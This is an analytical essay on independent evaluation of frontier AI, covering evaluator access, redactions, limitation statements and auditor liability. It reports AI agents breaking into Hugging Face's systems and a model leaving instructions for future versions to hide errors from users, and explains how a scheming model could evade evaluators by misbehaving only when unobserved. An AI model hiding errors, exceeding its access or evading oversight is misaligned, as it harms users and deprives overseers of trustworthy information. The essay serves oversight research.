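Investigators of the Hugging Face incident did reach conclusions, but they worked under tight limits. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

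The inquiry was originally meant to last two days. According to Reuters, the researchers noticed gaps in the records of the agents' actions and received a more complete set only on the last of three visits. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their findings on the incomplete set.

Even with six days, the three investigators had more records than they could read themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents with much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Readers need to know about this limit because more access would not have fixed it.

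The inquiry's limits don't make its findings wrong, but the findings cover only seven questions, not the whole incident. Readers easily mistake a limited conclusion for a broader one, as they did with the proof-of-reserves reports on crypto exchanges.

### What other reports leave out

METR tells readers more about its limits than most evaluators used to. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on leading AI models from 2023 to early 2025, some by the developers themselves and some by outsiders. They gave each report 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The averages for six of the nine topics were:

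| Topic | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators assessed | 1.25 |
| How they assessed it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| Their access and resources | 0.35 |
| How the developer chose and paid them | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports contained nothing about access, and none described it fully. Seventeen contained nothing about how the developer had chosen or paid the evaluators. Eighteen acknowledged some limitations, but usually in general terms. One OpenAI report, for example, discussed what the tests did not cover, such as classified information, but not the weaknesses of the tests.

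Staufer and colleagues place obsolescence criteria, and any plan to repeat the test, under the heading of what the evaluators assessed. That heading also covers more basic items, such as the evaluation's purpose and type, so its fairly high average does not show that reports told readers when the findings would lapse.

Like STREAM's checklist, the scores cover only disclosure, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed it would get the top score for review. The sample is also old for the field, and reports may have improved since.

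A short statement can cover all five points. For checkpoint 14, which scored 58 when the developer's threshold was 60, the evaluator might write:

> The evaluator tested checkpoint 14 through the developer's interface from 1 to 12 March. He did not see the weights or the training data, and he relied on the developer's word for the checkpoint number. The developer redacted one passage about the design of its filters, but the redaction does not affect the conclusion. The model would have reached the threshold if it had solved two more tasks. The finding lapses if the developer changes the checkpoint or its tools.

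The sentence about the redaction is the only one that he may need the developer's permission to print.

### Who controls the wording?

AI evaluators negotiate the form of their reports with each developer, whereas accountants follow a form set by a standards board. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find.

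METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of one such negotiation. It covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally from 16 February to 16 March. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

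But METR had also let any company leave silently before approving the release of its information. If six companies joined such an exercise and the two with the worst results dropped out, the public would read about the other four without learning that the average had improved because those two had left. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's pilot, but under those terms readers could not tell if it had.

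In the Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and an editor might have cut weak claims anyway, but readers have only METR's assurance that it omitted nothing important for the sake of those relations.

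In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had been seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was having employees watch the evaluators work.

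Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

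Confidential information is often also evidence about risk. For example, the amount of computation used to develop a model is commercially sensitive, but METR needed it to judge how far Opus 4 might exceed its predecessors. A developer can therefore weaken a report by removing the reasons for its conclusions, even if the conclusions stay the same.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work inside the company. The terms are more generous than those Reuters had described. Six METR staff have company computers and office space, and their access to internal systems is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how Anthropic's models are built.

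Anthropic plans three tiers of access, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (includes SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

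Anthropic can require METR to redact information only if it falls within narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or ask it to leave.

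METR's right to comment on redactions gives Anthropic a reason to make few of them. If METR wrote that Anthropic had hidden something important for no good reason, readers would probably suspect the worst. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has a weaker position because Anthropic must approve what it publishes. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

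### A pilot review at OpenAI

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine an internal monitoring system. The researchers had deep access to code and documentation, but OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the devices they used never left the building. CNA reported these terms when the two organisations published their summary on 22 October.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood had also agreed not to disclose redactions independently. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether a topic is missing because the researchers found nothing, because they left it out for brevity, or because OpenAI removed it. The researchers expect more openness in future evaluations.

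The evaluators clearly stated that their findings apply to the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked, and the summary came out 93 days after 21 July.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards. The two organizations reported this but said they had not verified it. Without that disclaimer, readers might assume that the researchers vouched for the fixes as well as the findings. OpenAI also said that the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards and would shape future work with outside evaluators.

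Delays before publication may become normal. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A delay is sensible when a report could help an attacker. But readers then learn about a system that has already changed, so the evaluator should either test the fix or state, as METR and Redwood did, that no independent party has tested it.

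### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four outside organisations. Each has a different task and different limits:

| Assessor | Task | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| Goodfire | Study the inside of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
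| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo stresses its "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo says it can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusion.

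Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says that a safety test ran on the wrong checkpoint and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but readers who see only "OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about testing" will struggle to decide how worried to be.

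Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an evaluator's terms. Transluce's staff start in early December and have six weeks for the assessment. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It controls the text of its report, apart from redactions that OpenAI can request.

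Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. If its most serious finding concerned such a model, the public report would omit it. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside the company's management will see them. But customers and regulators who read only the public report may wrongly conclude that Transluce found nothing more serious.

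Critics compared the agreements with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well discourage employees from reporting bad news about a manager.

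Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what the assessors examine. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners and deserved credit for doing this voluntarily, but he agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that there is a process for getting formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

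## Do disclaimers inform readers and protect assessors?

Even if Apollo explains how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, readers still have to notice the explanation and act on it. Assessors write limitation statements to help with this. They also write liability disclaimers, because anyone who loses money by relying on a mistaken report may try to sue.

### What readers think an assessor checked

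Legal scholars call auditors, credit rating agencies and similar firms "gatekeepers" because investors depend on them to check companies they can't check themselves. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, applies the idea to organisations that assess AI. She expects the existing "expectation gap" to widen. This is the difference between what the public assumes a gatekeeper has verified and the narrower job it did. Buyers who know little about an AI system will welcome any sign that somebody has checked it, and they are likely to read a certificate about one question, such as bias, as approval of the whole product.

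Disclaimers are harder to understand when people disagree about what their terms mean. Accountants have a fairly settled idea of what "material" means, but AI researchers, lawyers and policymakers still disagree about "fairness" and "explainability". A reader who learns that an auditor tested a system only for fairness may therefore not know what the auditor tested.

Suppose an auditor checks a hiring tool by comparing how often it approves women and men:

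| Applicants | Men approved | Women approved | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 360 of 900 | 350 of 900 | 0.97 |
| 50 and over | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.25 |
| All | 400 of 1,000 | 360 of 1,000 | 0.90 |

If the auditor reports only the 0.90, her figure is accurate, but an employer could easily miss how badly the tool treats older women. New York City's bias audits use a similar measure, the impact ratio, and Langenbucher notes that it captures some kinds of discrimination and misses others. Adding that she had not examined every form of discrimination would not help the employer much. If she wrote that she had not compared men and women within age groups, the employer would know what to ask for next.

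Even the better sentence works only on people who read it. Langenbucher makes a legal argument about readers but does not measure how many would notice the sentence or change a decision because of it. Its effect probably depends on the reader. The bank that ordered a desktop valuation had already agreed to its limits, whereas a job applicant may see only that the employer's software is "certified".

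Langenbucher proposes that assessors disclose their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and that each product get a compact certificate or score. A specialist could study the methods once and then compare products quickly. The aggregate disclosure would suit limits common to every audit, such as a test that exists only in English. But a limit specific to one audit, such as a developer's refusal to let the evaluator see its filters, would have to go on the compact certificate, which has less room for it.

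### California's required limitation statement

California has made limitation statements compulsory for some AI audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that AI companies need in order to comply with state law. Their reports must describe the audit's limits, including anything in scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

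Many AI evaluators have not met this standard, since most reports in the *Audit Cards* study contained nothing about access. But the auditor doesn't have to explain how a gap affects her conclusion. She also doesn't have to give the report to anyone but the auditee, which usually already knows what it withheld, and AB 1405 doesn't require the auditee to publish it. Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting rules by addressing the required subject matter and following their profession's standards.

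Another part of the law separates a disclaimer from the claim it qualifies. Registered auditors must display their registration number conspicuously in advertisements for these audits, but the state must warn the public on a government website that registration is not an endorsement. A customer who sees "registered AI auditor" in an advertisement could reasonably take it as a recommendation and never visit the site. Following the Australian valuers' advice to put a qualification beside the information it qualifies would have avoided this.

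### A certificate for faulty breast implants

Courts treated the same assessor very differently after a scandal over breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled its implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of the medically approved kind. To get the CE mark for medical devices, it had appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, an organisation authorised to check that products meet EU rules.

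A claimant named Schmitt sued TÜV in Germany, arguing that it should have made unannounced inspections and that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. A hypothetical manufacturer making 10,000 implants of 300 grams each would need three tonnes of silicone. If its invoices showed that it had bought only one tonne of the approved material, an assessor would want to know where the other two came from.

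Langenbucher describes how the courts responded:

| Court | Decision |
|---|---|
| Court of Justice of the EU, 2017 | A notified body has no general duty to visit unannounced, examine individual devices or review business records. National law determines whether patients can claim damages. |
| German Federal Court of Justice, 2017 | TÜV had fulfilled its duties and could rely on PIP's documents. |
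| French courts | TÜV had been negligent in issuing the certificates. |

The French decisions made compensation possible for thousands of victims. The German court has since held that third parties have no contractual claim against a notified body but may have a claim in tort (the law of wrongs outside contracts), depending on the facts. EU rules now require notified bodies to make unannounced visits.

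In this account, the courts disagreed about how much checking TÜV owed to patients, and the outcome did not turn on a disclaimer. The judgments are therefore only indirect evidence of how a disclaimer would fare. But suppose that an assessor in TÜV's position had written:

> The assessor relied on the manufacturer's documents and made no unannounced visits. If the manufacturer used a different material from the one in its documents, this certificate would not reveal it.

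A hospital that read this statement could have sent an implant to a laboratory. The patients would probably never have seen the statement. In court, it might help the assessor show that nobody should have relied on the certificate for more than it covered. But a judge who thought a careful assessor would have visited could also treat the statement as an admission that this assessor had not. The Australian and New Zealand guidance for valuers treats missed enquiries in much the same way.

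The evaluator who took the developer's word that the checkpoint was number 14 has the same problem. If the developer would have shown him a log confirming the number, which he could have checked in ten minutes, he might struggle to justify not asking for it, even though he told readers he hadn't verified the number.

### Claims against AI assessors in Europe

The EU's AI Act also relies on notified bodies for some systems, and it mostly lets national law determine those bodies' liability to patients, customers and other outsiders. Even within one country, how a claim is brought can depend on the type of assessment. In Germany, TÜV exercises public authority when it inspects cars, so claims are brought against the state, but it acts as a private contractor when it certifies products.

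The AI Act gives people harmed by AI no right to sue for damages. They may be able to sue under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and treats AI providers as manufacturers. But the directive doesn't apply to assessors, because they certify products rather than manufacture them. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025, and Langenbucher points out that the proposal would not have covered assessors either.

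Article 31(9) of the AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance, but doesn't make clear whose claims it must cover, so it may not protect the public. Langenbucher thinks the more likely reading is that the insurance need only cover the provider's claims. Suppose a notified body wrongly certifies a system, the provider spends €2 million withdrawing it, and users suffer €10 million of harm. A policy covering only the provider's claims could pay the €2 million but none of the €10 million. The users would have to pursue the provider, and might get nothing if it had gone bankrupt.

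### Should careful assessors pay for their mistakes?

Under a negligence rule, an assessor pays only if she was careless. Some scholars want gatekeepers in financial markets to face strict liability instead, which would make them pay even if they had been careful. Their proposals soften this liability, for example by capping the amount.

The disagreement is partly about how well reputation keeps assessors honest. If an auditor earns £1 million a year from each of 100 clients and would lose ten of them in a scandal, it would be foolish to risk £10 million a year to please one client. But if that client pays £30 million, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The threat of scandal is also weak if outsiders rarely find out what an auditor missed. Supporters of strict liability point to the credit rating agencies' failures in the 2008 financial crisis.

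Reputation may be an even weaker safeguard in AI. A new evaluation firm has little reputation to lose yet, and Langenbucher warns that it might rationally use generous assessments to attract business. Large accounting firms have more to lose, but they may also sell consulting to the companies they assess.

She nonetheless opposes strict liability for AI assessors. Many AI laws are vague, so neither assessors nor insurers can easily predict who would win a lawsuit, which makes insurance expensive. Assessors afraid of being sued might also demand precautions that do little good. Her best argument is that when an assessor has limited access, someone else could often have prevented the harm more cheaply.

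Suppose an evaluator charges £200,000 and, however careful he is, has a 1% chance of missing a fault that would cause £50 million of harm. Strict liability would cost him £500,000 on average, more than twice his fee. He would have to charge much more or turn down the work. Holding the developer liable would make more sense if it could have found the fault for £20,000 by searching records that it wouldn't show him.

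This argument is weaker for an evaluator such as METR at Anthropic, whose access is close to an employee's. Making limited access a complete defence would also reward evaluators for not pressing for more. A negligence rule seems better suited to both situations. A court could ask what a careful evaluator would have done with the same access, and whether they should have declined to give a conclusion. The limitation statement would then be useful evidence of what the evaluator knew about the gaps when signing the report.

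Langenbucher would rather raise the quality of assessments beforehand. She proposes accreditation and independence requirements for assessors. She also proposes a body inside the client company, similar to a board's audit committee, to help engineers and lawyers understand each other. These measures could prevent some bad reports, but they would not compensate anyone who relied on one.

### What an audit is worth in a Californian lawsuit

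Newsom signed SB 813 on the same day as AB 1405. SB 813 creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organization", for AI auditors with proven expertise. Neither law requires an AI company to commission an audit.

An early draft of SB 813 would have protected developers in court if an approved private body had certified their model. In a claim for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

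The signed version is much weaker. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an article for companies affected by the laws, calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

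An audit could also help the claimant. Suppose an auditor reports that a developer's safety tests covered only English, the developer releases the model in Korea anyway, and a user there is harmed. The developer could point out that it had commissioned an audit, but the claimant could reply that the auditor had warned it about this gap. A precise limitation statement therefore gives a developer a reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to ask the auditor for vaguer wording.

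The clause is about the defendant that developed, modified or used the AI system. It doesn't settle whether a member of the public can sue the auditor, or whether the auditor's disclaimer would defeat the claim. SB 813 also does not itself create liability solely for failing to meet one of its standards, but a claimant could still try to sue under ordinary negligence law.

AB 1405 deals with bad auditors mainly through the register. Anyone can report misconduct, and an auditor may not prevent her employees from doing so or punish them for it. If the state finds a violation, it can refer the case to the Attorney General. It can also remove the auditor from the register, after giving her notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. She must keep her reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. These records might matter to someone harmed years after the audit, but the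 law has no scheme to compensate that person.

Illinois has gone further in requiring audits but has done less to regulate the auditors. *The Korea Times' Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it? (2026)*, an opinion piece, explains that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have relevant expertise and share no financial interest with the developer. They need no licence, and no dedicated board can discipline them. The article argues that this is a normal stage for a new profession, as it was for electrical safety testing. For now, a reader with a complaint about an audit has no professional body to take it to.

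### Few precedents on AI

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, sets out how existing law might apply to AI harm that nobody caused deliberately. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's commentary on the statement, lists disclaimers among the practical safeguards that may prove important in AI disputes, along with good records, due diligence and human oversight. It also discusses possible liability for negligent statements by chatbots. People rely on an evaluator's report too, but the evaluator chose the words and had a chance to check them, which could make it easier to hold the evaluator responsible for them.

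Evaluators also face legal risks from developers. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that one speaker, Chowdhury, called for more legal protection for outside evaluators and mentioned software security as a field to learn from. A disclaimer addressed to readers would do little to protect an evaluator sued by a developer for breaking its terms of service during a test.

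Few cases about AI harm had reached the courts when the UK statement came out in July 2026, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). That covers AI harm in general, so a court may have ruled on an AI evaluator's report. But an evaluator who wants to know whether his disclaimer would hold up has little AI case law to consult, and the disagreement over TÜV suggests that the answer could depend on where the reader sues.

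## Do expiry dates and disclaimers suit AI models?

AI evaluators can't yet look up how much a disclaimer would protect them in court. They also have to decide whether to produce a dated report with a list of limits at all, and people who work on AI assessment disagree about that.

### Conclusions that lapse when something changes

Brundage and colleagues want a report to stay valid for as long as its assumptions hold. Under their "live certification", the auditor lists the conditions a certificate depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and sets criteria for what counts as a material change. The developer warns her of changes in advance, and if a condition fails, she flags or downgrades the certificate until she has reviewed it.

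Different parts of the company get different schedules:

| What the auditor checks | How often |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, incident response, security | Every six or 12 months, for example |
| Training runs, releases, serious incidents | When they happen |
| Settings, behaviour of the interface, how people use the model | Continuously, by automated monitoring |

If each finding lapses only when the thing it covers changes, no one has to pay for a new review of the safety culture each time a filter changes, or keeps relying on a finding about a filter that the developer removed months ago. Aviation already has a similar rule. An approved organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

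The difficulty is that auditors can't yet do most of this for AI. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, with very rough costs:

| Level | Typical work | Cost | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks or a few months, mostly through the interface | $300,000–600,000 | Yes |
| 2 | Months, with internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Soon |
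| 3 | Years, with access to everything relevant | Several million dollars a year | No |
| 4 | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | No |

Certificates that degrade automatically after a material change belong to level 3, which might become feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on the developer's word, and the audit's conclusions go out of date quickly. For now, a certificate would therefore lapse mainly when the developer disclosed a change, though cheap outside monitoring of the interface could catch some undisclosed changes.

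### The rules that accountants already have

In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) worries that people working on AI are reinventing a profession. The accountants' standard ISAE 3000 already covers independence, evidence, levels of assurance and the form of the report. Brown accepts that AI systems are more changeable than balance sheets, but thinks an audit is essentially a relationship between a claim, some evidence and an independent opinion, and that this works for any subject.

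Brown's best evidence is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation algorithms. The European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. Audit firms handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had documented its systems. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved because hardly any criteria existed, so each firm had to devise its own from the law. Brown concludes that the framework worked but lacked criteria.

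He has an interest in this conclusion, since his company, BABL AI, lobbied for the Commission's approach and certifies AI auditors. But he acknowledges that, besides criteria, auditors need guidance on systems whose answers vary from one run to the next, and that few people know both auditing and AI well. An auditor who rereads a balance sheet finds the same total, whereas a model might give a dangerous answer twice in 1,000 attempts. ISAE 3000 doesn't specify whether 1,000 attempts are enough or whether two failures are material.

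These gaps are large, but they don't justify new rules on independence or report wording. Brown is probably right that AI evaluators should borrow the existing ones. The standard is less help after the report is issued, because an accountant has no duty to keep checking once she has signed it. Monitoring after that point is the main thing Brundage and colleagues want to add.

### Assessing the training run

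Apollo Research thinks that waiting for the finished model to evaluate it may be too late. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues goals of its own while hiding its intentions or abilities from its developer. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing glaring while watched, and if evaluators understand its reasoning too poorly to predict what it would do in other circumstances.

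A model might meet neither condition halfway through training but both by the end. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints, and the model plans to deceive the developer in 6% of tests at checkpoint 9 but in none at checkpoint 20. Training may have removed the tendency, or the model may have learned to hide it. Someone who tests only checkpoint 20 won't know to check which happened.

Apollo wants outsiders to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and review the developer's decisions during training. The decisions matter because each can be sensible while their combined effect is bad. For example, a developer that sees alarming reasoning may add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. After enough rounds, it has in effect trained the model to produce reasoning that doesn't alarm anyone. The final checkpoint would look fine, and auditors could learn why only from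 a record of the decisions.

Some evidence suggests that training can reveal things worth knowing. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch article, mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions during training, advising them to hide errors from users. OpenAI found this itself, so one could argue that it doesn't need outsiders. Apollo answers that developers have little commercial reason to look for problems that don't show up in the product, and that nobody outside can check a developer's claim to have found nothing.

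Apollo says it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training, but thinks the possibility is enough to justify building up the practice of testing for it then, and plans to carry out such assessments itself. Nobody has yet seen a model that schemes in this full sense outside an experiment, so nobody knows how to check that the method works. The UK's AI Security Institute complained in a 2025 report that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* Testing more checkpoints could make the results less reliable by adding false alarms. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, an evaluator who runs it independently on 20 harmless checkpoints has a 64% chance of at least one.

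Embedded auditors still need to state limits and dates. Apollo's access at OpenAI covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods, so readers of its reports will need to know which ones.

### Credibility that nobody has earned

Some critics think that evaluations do more harm than good, however carefully evaluators word them. A bad result matters only if it has consequences, and where no law makes a developer hold back a dangerous model, evaluations mostly produce reassurance. Routine testing also shifts the burden of proof, because a company can carry on until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous, instead of having to show that the model is safe. Evaluators who depend on the company for access also have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

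On this view, a limitation statement matters little, because the public mostly learns that independent experts worked inside the company. OpenAI said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the White House accord that AI companies signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It could say this before any of the assessors had reported, and the statement would still have been true if they later found something terrible.

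The choice of assessors can add to the suspicion. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

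Supporters of evaluation reply that some laws now exist, in the EU, California, New York and elsewhere, and that legislators find it easier to require audits if somebody already knows how to do them. American drug regulation also developed in stages. Manufacturers had to prove only that a drug was safe until 1962, when they also had to prove that it worked. Outside reports do not always reassure people, either. Boise State Public Radio credits evaluators with raising public awareness of the risks, and METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate.

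The critics seem right that better wording can't fix this. Evaluators can use a disclaimer to tell readers what they didn't see, but it can't make a developer act on what they found. This is a stronger reason to want laws that attach consequences to bad results than to stop evaluating until those laws exist.

### Fixed dates and component dates

A home energy certificate can last ten years because walls and boilers change slowly and a mistaken rating does limited harm. Leading AI models change faster, and a mistaken rating of one can do more harm. If the software behind an interface changes every 152 days on average, the rough rate from the monitoring of 53 services described earlier, it has only about a 9% chance of staying unchanged for a year. The software would therefore usually change before a one-year certificate expired.

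An expiry date is more useful for dealing with changes outside the model. Suppose a developer publishes a checkpoint's weights for anyone to download. That checkpoint will never change, so a report that lapses only when the developer changes the model would never expire, even as people found better ways to use the checkpoint. An expiry date is a sensible backstop in this case, as it is for smart cards.

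Separate dates for each component work for land because a new lien doesn't alter what a 1955 map shows. They also suit the parts of an AI company that change slowly. For example, a review of who may approve a release is probably still useful after the developer changes a filter.

Expiry dates and disclaimers work badly for parts that interact. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful requests, an old model answers 100 and a filter stops 90 of those answers, so ten get through. The developer trains a new model that answers only 60. An auditor who combined this result with the old test of the filter would expect six to get through. But the new model words its answers differently, and the filter stops only half of them, so 30 get through. Both component tests were accurate and fairly recent, but the product now lets through three times as many harmful answers as before. The auditor has to test the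 parts together again whenever either one changes.

### What counts as a material change?

A shop that takes card payments can use the card industry's guidance to decide whether a change is significant. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no consensus on such questions, for example on how large a change in capability should require a new certification.

One solution is to list the causes for a new assessment, as the EU's Code of Practice does. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has suggested a similar list, which includes training a model further for a specialist field and letting it handle longer inputs. A list is easy to apply, but it might require a developer to pay for a new assessment after training its model to write better speeches, and it would not require one after a dangerous change that isn't listed.

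The alternative is to measure effects. Suppose a report lapses if the model's refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests falls by more than one percentage point. If the rate fell from 99% to 98%, the report would stay in force, although the model would now fail to refuse 20,000 in a million such requests instead of 10,000. Evaluators might not notice the fall. With 1,000 requests, they would expect ten failures before the change and 20 after, but the difference between two such counts typically varies by about five through chance alone, so a rise of ten would suggest a real change but not prove it.

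Small changes can also add up. Ten updates that each lower the refusal rate by half a point would take it from 99% to 94% without any of them ending the report's validity. The evaluator can prevent this by comparing each new version with the one he originally tested, instead of the one just before it. He also has to avoid suspending the certificate for every weekly adjustment, because customers will soon start ignoring suspensions.

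Accountants have no agreed figure for what counts as material either. They ask what would affect readers' decisions, and an AI evaluator could do the same by looking at how close the model is to a limit. If the model solved 58 of 100 hacking tasks and the developer has promised extra safeguards at 60, two more solved tasks would be material. If it solved only 20, ten more would not affect readers' decisions.

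He can therefore put a figure in each report. He should do so before the developer makes any changes, while neither of them knows which figure would be convenient. But this works only if the developer's framework contains a number to measure the distance from, and many frameworks are too vague to include one.

### Default values for what nobody has seen

An energy assessor can enter a typical value for a hidden wall because people have looked inside the walls of enough buildings of the same age to know what is typical. AI evaluators have no comparable population of models. Only a few companies make leading models, and a new model can differ from the last one in exactly the respect the evaluator can't see.

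A pessimistic default could still encourage developers to produce evidence. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 10 and refuses the other 60. It scores 30 if the evaluator counts refusals as failures, but 90 if he counts them as successes, which is above the developer's threshold of 60. Counting them as successes would give the developer good reason to lend him a version that doesn't refuse. With that version, he might find that the true score was 45. Similarly, he could assume that a filter doesn't work if he isn't allowed to examine it.

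The incentive disappears when no evidence could satisfy the evaluator. The owner of an insulated flat can look for the installer's invoice, but no document proves that a model isn't scheming. If evaluators assumed scheming whenever it couldn't be ruled out, every model would get the same verdict and developers would gain nothing by cooperating.

### Disclaimers of opinion and refused access

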